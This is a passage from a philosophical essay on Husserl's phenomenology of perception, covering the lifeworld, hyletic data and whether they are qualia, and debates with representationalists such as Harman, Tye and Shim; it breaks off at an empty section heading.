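Husserl's complaint in the note applies most directly to C. I. Lewis's notion of qualia among the later ones. Lewis distinguished the blue that appears to someone from the blue of the glaze, and Husserl would have objected to that distinction. Philosophers who treat qualia as properties of experiences need not say that anyone sees them, so they need not make the exchange Husserl complained of. They can agree that the red a person sees is on the apple and still claim that seeing it has a further quality of its own. The note therefore removes one familiar source of support for narrow qualia, but it does not refute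 them.

A later part of the *Crisis* explains why Husserl thought the exchange so damaging. He wrote that Locke treated the mind as an isolated space, or a writing tablet, "on which psychic data come and go". Locke could not avoid speaking of perceptions *of* things, but he never examined the "of". Husserl argued that if we are given only data, Berkeley was consistent in reducing bodies to complexes of data, and Hume in treating even the identity of a tree as a fiction. On Hume's view, what we call the same tree is only a series of appearances that association binds together. Husserl concluded that Hume "ends up, basically, in a solipsism", because no inference from data to more data could lead outside the mind.

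This is harsh on Locke, who allowed that bodies are coloured in the sense that they have the power to produce ideas of colour in us. Still, people don't seem to see such a power when they look at an apple, so Husserl's point about the exchange still holds. Locke also had an argument that deserves an answer. If someone puts a cold hand and a hot hand into the same lukewarm water, it feels warm to the cold hand and cool to the hot one. Locke reasoned that the water cannot be both, so the warmth and the coolness must be sensations.

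Husserl's reply, in effect, was that sensed qualities belong to things in relation to a perceiver whose body is in a certain state. In *Ideas II* he discussed santonin, a drug that can make everything look yellow. Someone who has taken it knows that the drug has changed her sight and not the colours of the world. She still takes an apple's colour to be the one that people with normal sight see in good light. Similarly, we don't trust a hand that has just been in ice to tell us how warm bathwater is. This account explains how we correct ourselves, but it makes colour depend on what counts as normal. If most people had red-green colour blindness, they would have no reason to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour, and on Husserl's account their lifeworld would contain different colours from ours. He could accept this, since he held that the lifeworld is relative to those who live in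 it, but he could not consistently say that the apple is red in an absolute sense.

According to *Sensations and Phenomenology*, Husserl's return to the lifeworld foreshadowed a turn in later philosophy away from sensations altogether. If so, Husserl did not complete the turn himself, since sensations still have a role in his theory of perception.

### Reading a pointer

Husserl also defended the lifeworld by arguing that the sciences depend on it. In the *Crisis*, he calls it the "meaning-fundament" of natural science. Da Silva (2022), in *Science and the Lebenswelt on Husserl's Philosophy of Science*, gives the simplest test case, a scientist looking to see which number a pointer indicates or, more accurately, which fuzzy range of the scale it lies within.

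Suppose a physicist reads an ammeter, which measures electric current, and sees the pointer between 3.1 and 3.2. She assumes that the pointer is really there, that it does not vanish when she blinks, and that her assistant can see it too. She uses no theory of the eye to establish this. If she has doubts, she looks again or asks the assistant to look. She also relies on the people who made the meter and taught her to use it, and on colleagues whose results she has only read. Husserl's example in the *Crisis* was Einstein's use of Albert Michelson's experiments on the speed of light. Einstein relied on Michelson as a person whom others could meet and whose apparatus they could copy, and he did not need a psychological or physical theory of him.

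Da Silva asks why physicists test their theories by looking if they regard the senses as deceptive in principle. Automation does not remove this problem, because even when a detector runs unattended, somebody has to build it, check it and eventually read the results.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars accepted something like this dependence but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1962 he distinguished two "images" of human beings in the world. The *manifest image* contains persons and ordinary coloured objects, while the *scientific image* contains things nobody perceives, such as particles, which scientists use to explain how those persons and objects behave. Sellars granted that scientists had built the second image from the first and could not have built it otherwise, but he denied that this makes the manifest image true. Similarly, people worked out that the earth turns partly by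 watching the stars appear to move across the sky, and this was legitimate evidence even though the stars were not circling them.

Sellars discussed an ice cube that looks pink all the way through. Since a collection of colourless particles is not pink in that way, he tried to locate the pink in the states of the person who sees it. Husserl criticised this same move in the tradition after Galileo. The lifeworld resembles Sellars's manifest image in what it contains, but Husserl regarded it as the world itself, as people encounter it, rather than as an image or a theory. On his view, physicists describe this same world more exactly, and their description does not conflict with the everyday one. Sellars thought that the two descriptions do conflict and that the scientific one takes precedence.

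Sellars's point is strong for colours. The physicist needs the pointer to be where it looks to be, but her measurement does not depend on whether the pointer is really red. A chemist who reads litmus paper does depend on a colour, but he only needs red to go reliably with acid, which it could do even if the red were in his mind. The dependence of science on perception therefore shows that physicists cannot treat the perceived world as entirely an illusion, but it does not show that colours belong to things. Husserl can support that claim only with his description of how we experience colours and his criticism of the reasons people have given for locating them elsewhere.

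### Was Husserl an instrumentalist?

Instrumentalists hold that scientific theories are tools for predicting what we observe, and that we need not take them to be true of things we cannot observe, such as electrons. Some of Husserl's remarks sound instrumentalist. He called the perceived world the only real one, and wrote that mathematical science dresses it in a "garb of ideas". Da Silva comes close to reading him this way. He says that for Husserl the mathematical book of nature is a novel rather than a picture, though one from which we can infer a good deal about the world we experience.

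Da Silva also thinks that Husserl asked too much of science by requiring, as da Silva reads him, that each scientific proposition express an idealised version of some possible experience. Quantum mechanics does not meet this condition, because it describes a particle by a wave function, usually written ψ, whose values are complex numbers that correspond to no experience. On the standard interpretation, only the square of its modulus, |ψ|², has a physical meaning. It is the probability density for finding the particle at a given place. If ψ is 0.3 + 0.4i there, |ψ|² is 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25, the same as if ψ were 0.5. Da Silva quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl's view that physical theories touch reality only at a few points, and concludes that science has to leave lived reality behind to do its work. The objection is a good one if Husserl did impose the condition. It does not affect the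 weaker claim that somebody must at some point check the theory by looking, which is all that the ammeter example supports.

Other passages point away from instrumentalism. In *Ideas I* Husserl wrote that the thing the physicist holds, weighs and puts in a furnace is the same thing that has the temperature and electrical resistance physicists describe. He dismissed as mythology the idea of a true reality hidden behind everything we could experience. His account is natural for water or a lump of copper, but harder to apply to electrons, because nobody has ever seen one.

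In 1990, Gail Soffer examined how Husserl's critique of Galileo bears on scientific realism, and scholars have disagreed about this since. Harald Wiltsche argued in 2012 that Husserl's theory of knowledge leads to anti-realism about the unobservable, because it traces all justification back to what can be given in experience. Lee Hardy's 2013 book separates laws from entities. On Hardy's reading, Husserl treated exact laws as instruments, which is understandable, since no actual cannonball follows a perfect parabola. Someone can hold this view of laws and still believe that unobservable particles exist.

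In *What is the Crisis of Western Sciences?*, Trizio (2016) rejects the instrumentalist reading. He points out that Husserl never doubted the theoretical achievements of physics, and that the "crisis" Husserl described was philosophy's failure to provide the sciences with foundations. For Husserl, a technique that made good predictions but yielded no truths about its objects would not be a science at all, so it could not be a science in crisis. Trizio thinks readers have misunderstood Husserl's remark about the garb of ideas. One can warn against confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models without denying that the model captures something about that thing.

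Trizio seems right about what Husserl believed. Wiltsche asks whether Husserl's principles entitled him to believe it, and respect for physics does not show that they did. The answer matters little for colours, however, because someone who believes in electrons can still say that an apple is red, unless she also believes that the apple has only the properties that physics describes.

### Homeworlds and alienworlds

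Physics is supposed to be the same everywhere, but the lifeworld varies between societies. Husserl observed that when we find ourselves in an alien society, the facts that people there regard as settled "are by no means the same as ours". His examples, which New Learning Online's *Edmund Husserl on the Lifeworld* reprints, were the people of the Congo and Chinese peasants. If each society has its own truths, there might be many lifeworlds, and none of them would be common ground for science.

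In manuscripts of the 1930s Husserl distinguished the *homeworld* (*Heimwelt*), a person's familiar background of customs and norms, from the *alienworld* (*Fremdwelt*), in which other customs hold. He thought that each notion depends on the other. Someone who has always eaten with a fork may not realise that this is a custom until she visits people who use chopsticks. But she can find their way of eating strange only because she has her own. In the *Crisis* Husserl used this idea to explain how philosophy began. Greek sea traders met other highly civilised peoples, realised that their own view of the world was one among several, and began to look for truths that would hold for everybody.

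However much lifeworlds differ, Husserl wrote, they have a general structure that is "not itself relative". Every lifeworld contains things in space and time that behave in fairly regular ways, and people experience these things from the position of a living body. The space of the lifeworld contains edges and surfaces, but not the perfect lines and planes of geometry. Husserl's list of what Europeans, Indians and Chinese agree about includes sensed qualities as well as shape and motion. For example, people who associate white with weddings and people who associate it with mourning can both see which dress is white.

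Barry Smith's *Common Sense* supports the idea of a stable core with the anthropologist Robin Horton's distinction between two kinds of theory. *Primary theory* concerns the medium-sized objects that people everywhere push, carry and bump into, while *secondary theory* concerns hidden causes, such as spirits or germs, about which societies differ widely. Smith concedes that the line is hard to draw, because people also use theories from engineering or economics when they plan their day. A further difficulty is that Husserl arrived at his universal structures by varying examples in imagination to see what could not be otherwise, and somebody who does this may mistake a habit of her homeworld for a necessity.

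Colour cannot be one of the structures that every lifeworld must have, because a community of people blind from birth would have a lifeworld with houses, tools and neighbours but without colours. Differences in colour vocabulary are a less serious problem for Husserl. Some languages have one word for green and blue, and Russian has two basic words where English has only "blue", but a speaker of any of these languages can match a blue cup with another of the same shade. Husserl can still maintain that bodies in any lifeworld have sensed qualities of some kind. A blind carpenter finds the edge of a plank by its hardness and grain, and if the plank had no texture, temperature or resistance, she could not find its shape.

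## Are Husserl's sensations the same as qualia?

When a blind carpenter runs her finger along a plank, she feels the wood. Husserl thought that she also has sensations of touch, which she needs in order to feel the wood but does not ordinarily notice. In *Ideas I* he called such sensations *hyletic data*, from the Greek *hyle*, meaning matter. They are the closest thing in his philosophy to qualia in the narrow sense, the intrinsic and non-representational properties that some philosophers use to explain what experiences are like. How close they are depends on the role he gave them in perception, and he revised part of his view after 1913.

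### Sensation and apprehension

Husserl classed data of colour, touch and sound, and sensations of pleasure, pain and tickling, as hyletic. He wrote that such data have "nothing of intentionality" in themselves. The carpenter's sensation is not, on its own, a sensation of a plank or of anything else. It helps to present a plank because she takes it in a certain way, which Husserl called *apprehension*. Apprehension is not an inference or a decision, since her attention stays on the wood.

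In *Logical Investigations*, Husserl imagined a consciousness that has the same sensations as ours but has never experienced the world. It sees no houses and hears no dogs barking because it lacks apprehension, so its sensations do not indicate anything to it. In *Ideas I* he was more cautious and left open whether sensations ever occur without apprehension, as "formless stuffs", and whether apprehension can occur without sensations, as "stuffless forms".

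The same sensations can also help to present different things. A visitor to a waxworks sees a figure and for a moment cannot tell whether it is a person or a dummy. She alternates between seeing it as one and as the other, although the hair and clothes look the same throughout. Shim (2011), in *Representationalism and Husserlian Phenomenology*, quotes a lecture in which Husserl said that "one and the same supply of hyletic data" underlies both ways of seeing the figure.

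Husserl described hyletic data as "lived through" rather than perceived, but he did not mean that they are unconscious. Daniele Nuccilli explains in *The Thought of Leopold Blaustein in Context* (Płotka and Božič 2025) that Husserl distinguished several senses of "consciousness" in lectures of 1906–07. In one sense, a person is conscious of everything she lives through, including sensations she has not yet related to any object. In another, she is conscious only of what her experience is directed at. The visitor is conscious of her colour-sensations in the first sense and of the wax figure in the second.

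### A red ball under a lamp

Husserl's usual reason for separating sensations from the qualities of things was that a surface of one colour does not look uniform. His example in *Logical Investigations* is a red ball. Suppose a woman sees the ball on a table under a lamp. She takes it to be the same red all over, even though a spot near the top looks almost white, the side towards the lamp looks scarlet, and the underside looks close to brown. The white spot slides across the ball when she moves her head, and the whole ball darkens when she dims the lamp, but she does not conclude that its colour has changed.

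On Husserl's account, the red that stays the same is a quality of the ball as she perceives it, while her colour-sensations, which are parts of her perceiving, change from moment to moment. In *Ideas I*, he describes a similar case, in which someone looks out at a tree in the garden. As the viewer steps up to the window and moves her eyes along the branches, the trunk's unchanging colour appears to her through a continuous series of sensations.

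Husserl insisted that a colour-sensation and the colour it helps to present are different kinds of thing. When we see a red ball, the sensation does not cover a surface as the ball's colour does, so it is not a small red expanse inside the mind. We call both "red" only because the sensation helps to present the colour. This makes it hard to say what the sensation is like in itself. He acknowledged that we can describe the components of a perception only by referring to what it is a perception of, here the red of the ball. Believers in "mental paint" have the same difficulty, since they do not think that the paint is literally red either.

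### The difference from sense-data

A sense-datum theorist would argue that if the ball's underside looks brown, the viewer must be seeing something brown. Since the ball is not brown, she would conclude that the viewer directly sees a sense-datum and sees the ball only by way of it. Husserl denied that the viewer sees any such item. He wrote in *Logical Investigations*, "I do not see my sensations", and said there that someone at a concert hears the singer's song, not auditory sensations. In lectures of 1904–05, according to Nuccilli, he accused the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach of confusing the content of sensation with the perceived object.

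Husserl's regress argument against inner pictures does not count against his own theory, since nobody has to perceive a sensation in order to perceive the ball. The theory's weak point is that he often says we "interpret" our sensations. People usually notice a signature or an X-ray before they interpret it, but Husserl uses the word for something that happens to sensations nobody has noticed, so the comparison with ordinary interpretation does little to explain how it works.

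### The case for identifying them with qualia

Shim argues that hyletic data are "phenomenal qualia", specifically those of the senses. They belong to the experience rather than its object, they have no intentionality of their own, and a person can become aware of them by reflecting. Husserl himself used the word "quale" in the 1907 lectures published as *Thing and Space*, where he distinguished an appearance from what appears in it and said of the appearance: "I find sensory quale, the pre-empirical sensory datum". The wording is suggestive, but C. I. Lewis gave "quale" its technical use only in 1929, and Husserl may have meant only a sensed quality. Shim's case is stronger when it relies on the role Husserl gave to the data than when it relies on this wording.

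Shim imagines someone who can pronounce German but does not yet understand it. When she reads a passage aloud, there is something it is like for her to hear herself make the sounds. Later she learns the language and reads the passage again. Some philosophers think that understanding it adds a further felt quality to the sound. Husserl might have agreed, but he would not have called that quality hyletic. So even on Shim's reading, hyletic data make up only the sensory part of what reading the passage is like.

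In an earlier article, *The duality of non-conceptual content in Husserl's phenomenology of perception* (2005), Shim argued that hyletic data also have no bearing on whether a perception is correct. This follows from their lack of intentionality. The woman perceives the ball correctly if it is red and round, and incorrectly if it is green. Her sensation does not present the ball as any particular way, so it cannot be correct or incorrect.

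Williford (2013), in *Husserl's hyletic data and phenomenal consciousness*, argues that Husserl needed such data to help explain why we perceive things "in the flesh". When the woman looks at the red ball, she gains something she did not have when she thought of it from the next room. In Williford's view, part of this is a layer of sensation that does not represent anything and has a definite character, which she can discover but did not create. Even if she decides to think of the ball as a planet or a cherry, she cannot choose to have a different sensation while she looks at it.

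Williford also regards this layer as a bridge between consciousness and the world beyond it, and argues that physicalists can accept it. One obstacle is the "grain problem", which is related to Sellars's worry about the pink ice cube. An expanse of colour seems smooth and continuous, while a brain consists of many separate particles, so it is hard to see how a colour-sensation could be a state of the brain. Williford thinks physicalists can overcome this difficulty.

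The contrast between seeing and merely thinking is the best reason to believe that perception has a sensory component, but it does not show that this component represents nothing. Someone could reply that the only difference is that the woman is aware of far more of the ball's features when she sees it than she was when she thought of it, down to the exact shade at each point.

### Looking for the sensations

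Smith (1977), in *A phenomenological examination of Husserl's theory of hyletic data*, argues that nobody can find hyletic data in experience. By Husserl's definition, the data have no meaning in themselves, but a person can intuit something, or have it given to her, only if it has some meaning for her. Since phenomenologists are supposed to describe what they find in experience, Smith concludes that phenomenology contains no evidence that hyletic data exist.

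Husserl had anticipated part of this. Reflection changes an experience, so he warned in *Ideas I* against attributing the features of the new experience to the old one. While the woman was looking at the ball, her colour-sensations were components of her seeing, and she was not attending to them. When she reflects, she attends to them. Husserl could therefore reply to Smith that reflection gives the sensations the meaning they had lacked, because she now takes them *as* sensations of colour.

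This reply shows how she might come to be aware of hyletic data, but it weakens the evidence for the original theory. On reflection she finds a sensation that she has already apprehended. She has only indirect grounds for thinking that it was there before she made it an object. She may still retain the perception she had a moment ago, but what she retains seems to be mostly the ball.

Even Dorion Cairns, an American student of Husserl's who later translated *Cartesian Meditations*, had trouble finding hyletic data. He had looked for them in what he took to be the whole field of "immanence", or what belongs to consciousness itself. In *Conversation with Husserl, 11/7/31*, his note on a talk with Husserl in July 1931, Cairns concluded that this field did not contain what Husserl meant by hyletic data, and that it was "small wonder that I did not find it there". He blamed his own understanding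 of the term. One might also wonder whether hyletic data are a component of every perception, if a trained student of the method could look for them and miss them.

The doubts are greatest about colour. Shim, who defends hyletic data in general, refers readers to a 2008 article by Walter Hopp for "compelling reasons to be suspicious" of them in experiences of colour. The red ball example also gives a reason for doubt, because the white spot and brownish underside seem to be on the ball, as effects of the lamp, rather than in the viewer. A friend who takes the viewer's chair will see the spot in the same place, a camera put there will record it, and a painter will mix brown to show the underside. The changing shades are therefore ways the ball looks from a certain place in a certain light, and these are no more private than the way the die looks from one side of a table.

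Husserl came close to saying this himself. In *Ideas I* he noted that when our apprehension of a colour changes, the way the colour is given also changes on the side of the object, for example in how it is oriented towards us. But if the changing look already belongs to the ball as it appears, the example shows only that the ball's colour differs from how that colour looks under the lamp, and Husserl needed a separate argument to show that a changing sensation underlies the changing look.

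Two of Husserl's early readers kept sensations but gave them a different role. Nuccilli explains that Wilhelm Schapp, who wrote his doctorate under Husserl, held in 1910 that what we sense can present a thing directly, without an act that interprets the sensation. When a grey helmet shines in the sun, the glare may hide the helmet's own grey. Once the viewer can make out that grey, she sees the helmet without having to add an apprehension to a sensation. Schapp also observed that we can see that honey is sticky and that a lamp's brass is smooth without touching them.

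Leopold Blaustein, a Polish philosopher who attended some of Husserl's lectures in 1925, argued that sensations are foreign to the self and so cannot be parts of consciousness. He placed them in a "phenomenal world" of flat coloured expanses. We are directly aware of these expanses and interpret them as the visible sides of solid objects. This gives sensations a definite location, but it also makes them things that stand between us and the objects, much like sense-data. Schapp's proposal avoids that result and agrees better with Husserl's claim that we see things themselves. It is less convincing about shadows and reflections, which Schapp treated as mere sensations even though a shadow on a ball is as public as the ball's colour.

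### Do sensations wait for a form?

Aron Gurwitsch (1901–1973), a phenomenologist who drew on Gestalt psychology, objected to the division of perception into stuff and form. The founders of Gestalt psychology studied how people perceive organised wholes, using figures such as a row of six dots spaced in twos. Someone who looks at the row sees three pairs, without first seeing six dots and then grouping them. If one end dot disappears and another appears at the opposite end, at the right distance, a dot that was the right half of a pair can become the left half of a new one. It then looks different, although it has not moved. Gurwitsch held that what we perceive is organised from the start, with no formless layer beneath it for an act of consciousness to work on.

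Gurwitsch also charged Husserl with accepting what Gestalt psychologists called the *constancy hypothesis*. *Framing the Senses* (Hulot 2024) defines this as the assumption that sensory contents stay the same whatever meanings people give them. The waxworks example relies on this assumption, because Husserl said that the visitor's sensations remain the same while she sees first a person and then a dummy. Gurwitsch could reply that the figure's cheek may begin to look hard and shiny once she realises it is wax, so the sensory part of her experience changes too. Husserl is not entitled to answer that she has not moved and the same light is reaching her eyes, because that is a fact of optics and he has suspended all scientific assumptions.

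The complaint that Husserl's sensations are formless is less fair. In his first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), Husserl discussed groups that we recognise at a glance without counting their members. Zincq (2017), in *Sens et non-sens de l'hylétique dans la phénoménologie de Husserl*, points out that Husserl treated the unity of such a group as part of what the senses provide, not as the product of a further mental act. In *Ideas I*, too, colour-data join up into a visual field. Without apprehension they do not refer to an object, but they can still have some order among themselves. Zincq concludes that Husserl gave sensations a founding role in perception throughout his career.

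### Bodily sensations

In *Embodiment and phenomenal qualities*, Gallagher (2011) suggests that the old dispute about hyletic data can help with the current one about qualia, because people in both have tended to ignore the body. Gallagher proposes a fully embodied conception of hyletic experience, as part of an "enactive" account on which a living creature perceives by moving about and exploring.

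Husserl's kinaesthetic sensations, the felt movements of the body, fit his description better than colours do. Someone reading a page moves her eyes along each line without noticing, but she can feel the movement if she stops and retraces it. The feeling is not a property of the print, yet she could not have read the line without moving her eyes. Shim regards such sensations as the clearest examples of hyletic data but concedes that they do not help to explain what a colour-sensation would be.

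Bodily sensations may not be as free of intentionality as Husserl's definition requires, however. When the reader feels her eyes move, she seems to be aware of her eyes and what they are doing. If so, the feeling is directed at a part of her own body. Attention to the body makes it easier to believe in sensations that we live through without noticing, but it does not give a clear example of a sensation that is about nothing.

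### Husserl's later account

Husserl always rejected *sensualism*, the theory that conscious life is built out of sensations. In *Ideas I* he wrote that sensations are meaningless in themselves and that no mixture of them could produce a meaning. Critics still thought he kept too much of the theory. *Sensations and Phenomenology* criticizes his "unquestioning adherence to the theory of sensation", and Yang (2020), in *Woher kommt die Hyle?*, discusses the objection that his hyletic datum is a dead thing left over from the sensualists. By 1929 Husserl partly agreed. Hulot reports that in *Formal and Transcendental Logic* he called the division between sensation and apprehension useful for beginners but warned that it could lead back into a "sensualism of data".

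He had limited the division from the start. *Ideas I* treats experiences as finished units that occur in time, and explicitly leaves aside the "dark depths" of the consciousness in which their temporal character arises. In his later, *genetic* account, he asked how experiences of a certain kind come about. To hear a two-second tone as one tone, a listener must retain its beginning while she hears its end. The sensation is therefore already the result of a synthesis in time, even if she does not know what instrument is playing.

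Association also helps organize sensations. Several red patches on a white ground form a group because they resemble one another, and they stand out because they contrast with the white. This happens before the viewer takes them to be tomatoes on a tablecloth. Husserl concluded in *Experience and Judgment* that sensuous data are "already the product of a constitutive synthesis". The synthesis is passive, meaning that the viewer does nothing to bring it about.

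Hulot stresses that much of the earlier view survives. The red patches group together because they are alike, so each must already have a definite colour. On this point Husserl stayed close to his teacher Carl Stumpf, who held that a tone has its own pitch and loudness whatever tones come after it. According to Hulot, Husserl held that neither beliefs nor sensory surroundings alter sensations, and that a core of sensory experience is the same across cultures.

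One of the passages Hulot cites in support concerns a Bantu visitor to a European park, who would see the houses and churches as things in space without understanding what their builders intended. This is weak evidence about sensations, because the visitor and the gardener could agree that a church is tall and grey even if their sensations differed in the way Lewis imagined. Hulot acknowledges that the evidence has to be indirect, since nobody can have another person's sensations.

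The theory of *Ideas I* fits the narrow sense of "qualia" fairly well. Its hyletic data are components of experience with a definite character of their own, and they represent nothing. But they explain only part of what an experience is like, because seeing a dummy as a person presumably differs from seeing it as a dummy even if the data are the same. They also cannot vary as freely as many believers in narrow qualia would like. Husserl claimed that a tree can appear exactly as it does in a given perception only with those same hyletic data. If that is true, two people whose sensations of coffee differed could not taste it as having exactly the same features.

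Husserl seems to have relaxed this claim later. Cairns records him as saying that when the eyes change focus, visual sensations vary without changing the coloured shape a person sees. Shim similarly uses the felt movements of the body as evidence against representationalism, the view that what an experience represents fixes what it is like. So Husserl left some room for qualia in the narrow sense, though more for the feeling of moving one's eyes than for the look of red.

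Husserl's later, genetic account leaves even less room for qualia in the narrow sense. A tone-sensation still has its own pitch, but it also involves an awareness of what has just sounded and an anticipation of what is about to, so it is no longer wholly without intentionality. A philosopher can consider the pitch apart from all this, but nobody ever hears a pitch that does not last. The broad sense of "qualia" fits the later theory better, because what it is like to hear the tone includes its going on and its standing out from the silence, which Husserl was now trying to explain.

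## Is what an experience is like fixed by what it presents?

Representationalists hold that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it presents things as being. This rules out qualia in the narrow sense, for which Husserl's theory of sensation left a little room. If representationalists are right, the coffee drinker who rejects narrow qualia is right too. Much of the case for representationalism rests on what people find when they attend to their own experience.

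### The transparency thesis

The best-known example, from Harman's *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* (1990), is a woman called Eloise who looks at a tree. The colours she experiences all seem to her to be features of the tree and its surroundings, not of her experience. Harman invites readers to look at a tree and try to "turn your attention to intrinsic features of ...". He predicts that they will find only features of the tree, including how it looks "from here".

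Shim quotes Tye's example of a blue square. If you try to attend to your experience of the square, apart from the square itself, your awareness seems to "slip through the experience to blueness and squareness". The *transparency thesis* is the claim that this always happens. Moore came close to this thesis in 1903, when he called the sensation of blue "diaphanous", but he added that you can distinguish the sensation if you look hard enough and know that there is something to look for.

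Eloise does know that she is seeing a tree. Tye, in *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, compares her with someone who hears a kitchen timer and so knows that the muffins in the oven behind him are done. He is aware *that* they are cooked, but he is aware *of* only the timer. In the same way, Tye thinks, Eloise is aware that she is having an experience, but she is aware of only the tree and its features.

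Some critics think transparency is only a matter of degree. Amy Kind points out that we usually see straight through a window, but can see the pane itself if we tilt our heads or the light is right. Tye replies that glass is only nearly transparent, whereas experience is perfectly so. Brian Loar, in *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, accepts that normal visual experience is transparent but holds that we can discern qualia if we adopt a different mode of attention. Block gives the example of blurred vision, where someone who takes off her glasses can attend to the blur without supposing that the tree she is looking at has gone fuzzy. A representationalist can answer that her experience now leaves open exactly where the tree's edges are, which is a difference in how it presents the tree. This seems a good answer for blur, but representationalists have to work out a new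 one for each new case.

Harman's prediction concerns only what attention finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) points out that, even if the prediction is correct, the argument for representationalism also needs the premise that we could find any further quality if there were one. Husserl thought that reflection can make us aware of the sensations we ordinarily live through without noticing, so he would have accepted something like this premise but rejected Harman's prediction.

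### Weak and strong representationalism

Shim distinguishes two versions of representationalism. Let *q* be what an experience is like and *r* its representational content, meaning how it presents things as being.

- Weak representationalism: if *q* changes, then *r* changes.
- Strong representationalism: *q* changes if and only if *r* changes.

The content *r* includes more than which object someone sees. A person who walks round a house sees the same house throughout, but *r* changes because different windows come into view and the walls look different from each place. A change in the light can also change *r*.

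Weak representationalism is enough to rule out inverted qualia. If two people taste coffee as having exactly the same features, what tasting it is like must be the same for both. But it allows *r* to change while *q* stays the same. Strong representationalists rule this out too, because they take *q* to be identical with some representational content, or to consist in it. Tye complained that the weak thesis "cries out for further development", since it does not explain why *q* never changes without a change in *r*. Identity would explain this, because nothing can vary independently of itself. However, the "if and only if" does not prove identity. The two pans of a balance are distinct, even though one goes down if and only if the other goes up.

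These labels are not standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "weak representationalism" for the much milder claim that sensory experiences have representational content, which many believers in qualia accept. A counterexample to Shim's weak thesis must be a case in which *q* changes while *r* stays the same. A case in which *r* changes while *q* stays the same would refute only the strong thesis. Shim thinks Husserl's work supplies cases of both kinds.

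### The waxwork

In the waxworks, the visitor sees a figure first as a person and then as a mannequin, and Husserl held that her sensations stay the same. Shim identifies those sensations with *q*. If *r* includes whether the figure is a person or a mannequin, then *r* has changed while *q* has not, and strong representationalism is false.

A strong representationalist can reply that only the visitor's belief has changed. On this view, her eyes give her information about a shape with certain colours, hair and clothes, and that information fits either belief. Husserl denied that only the belief changes. In *Thing and Space* he wrote that the same sensations can ground "perceptions of different objects", and Shim explains how this might work. Someone who takes the figure to be human expects it to breathe, speak or perspire, so she looks for signs of life. The visible parts of the figure look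 to her like parts of a living body.

Husserl has the stronger argument here. Suppose the visitor has read the label and is certain that the figure is wax. It may still look for a moment about to turn its head, and then look like a dummy again. Her belief has not changed, so the difference between the two experiences cannot be only a change of belief.

Shim then presents the strong representationalist with a dilemma. Tye accepts that a belief can affect how a figure looks, as when someone who thinks the duck-rabbit drawing shows a duck sees a duck. But he also holds that perceptual content is *non-conceptual*, meaning a person can have it without having the concepts needed to describe it, and he denies that thinking has its own felt quality. Shim asks what non-conceptual difference there could be between seeing the duck and seeing the rabbit. If the difference is conceptual, either *q* stays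 the same while *r* changes, or thinking has a felt quality after all.

Neither part of the dilemma is decisive. The duck faces one way and the rabbit the other, and someone could see that difference without having the concept of a duck or a rabbit. The waxwork case is harder to explain this way, since the woman and the mannequin face the same way, but the cheek might look soft one moment and hard the next. A strong representationalist could also accept that thought has a felt quality and claim that this quality is identical with a content. Tye would have to give up one of his views to say so, but he could remain a strong representationalist.

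The waxwork example also depends on what *q* includes. Seeing a stranger who seems to look back at you is different from seeing a dummy, so if *q* is everything that the experience is like, it changes along with *r*, as strong representationalists predict. The waxwork is a counterexample to their view only if *q* is limited to sensations and those sensations stay the same. Husserl assumed that they do, but Gurwitsch had reason to doubt it.

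### The tennis match

A representationalist can attribute the changing shades of the red ball under the lamp to the light and the viewer's position, both of which affect *r*. Shim therefore concedes that the ball is not a case in which *q* changes while *r* stays the same. Shim relies instead on Husserl's kinaesthetic sensations, the felt movements of the body.

Suppose a spectator sitting some way from a tennis court follows a long rally by turning her head from side to side. When her neck gets tired, she keeps her head still and moves only her eyes. She may not notice the switch, but if she reflects, she can tell that turning her head feels different from moving her eyes. The match looks much the same to her throughout. Shim argues that *q* has therefore changed while *r* has not, so even weak representationalism is false.

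One reply is that her movement is only a condition of seeing what she sees, just as a person has to stand in front of a house to see its front. But no particular movement is necessary. Shim adds the example of someone watching a rocket rise, who can tilt her head back or lean back from the base of her spine. The two movements feel different, but she can see the same thing either way.

A representationalist might say instead that the feelings are irrelevant because the spectator is absorbed in the match and does not notice them. Shim answers that something can be part of a person's experience without her noticing it. Husserl also thought that these feelings contribute to what she sees. In *Thing and Space* he wrote that "without their aid, there is no physical object there". The spectator, like the woman watching the die, needs these feelings to tell her own movements from those of the ball,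 so it is hard to treat them as irrelevant.

The successful reply is that *r* includes her own body. Tye treats pains and itches as representing conditions of the body, and the feeling of her head turning can likewise represent her head as turning. It can do this even if, as Husserl might object, it gives her no information about the ball. The feeling can also be mistaken, since a dizzy person may feel that her head is turning when it is still. This example suggests that Husserl was wrong, in at least some cases, to count dizziness among the sensations that are directed at nothing.

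Once *r* includes the position and movement of her head and eyes, it changes when the spectator stops turning her head, just as *q* does. Shim compares everything that the experience is like with only part of its content, the match as seen. The whole of *q* and the whole of *r* both change, while the visual part of each changes little. The example therefore does not refute weak representationalism. A spectator who examines her experience will find her own neck as well as the match, so Harman's prediction needs a small amendment.

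### Colours on things

Husserl and Harman would both have said that the green of the leaves is on the tree. Harman's "from here" is also close to what Husserl meant by an adumbration. Tye agrees that the green is on the tree, but he now goes further and argues that the colour a person sees *is* what her experience is like.

Suppose Eloise looks up to decide whether the sky is pure blue or slightly reddish. In attending to the sky's colour, she also attends to what her experience is like. Tye argues that if these were two properties, one of the sky and one of her experience, she could attend to either one alone. She can't, so he concludes that there is only one property, which belongs to the sky if it belongs to anything. The weak step is the claim that she could attend to them separately if there were two, because a believer in qualia might say that she can attend to the quality of her experience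 only by attending to the sky.

Husserl would have rejected the conclusion for another reason. Seeing the blue sky and remembering it differ in what he called their "quality". Jorba Grau (2011), in *La intencionalidad*, stresses that for Husserl we live through this quality, so imagining something feels different from perceiving it. Even if Eloise remembers exactly the shade she saw, remembering it is not like seeing it. Tye could answer that memory presents the sky as past, or in less detail. That would explain the difference for most actual memories, but he would then need more than the colour to explain what the experience is like.

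Most representationalists accept that a colour can be represented without anything looking that colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone sending the word "red" in Morse code, which makes nothing look red. Tye therefore requires sensory content to be non-conceptual and "poised" to affect beliefs and desires. Husserl's act-quality serves a similar purpose, but he did not explain it by a state's causal role.

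### Is directedness a causal relation?

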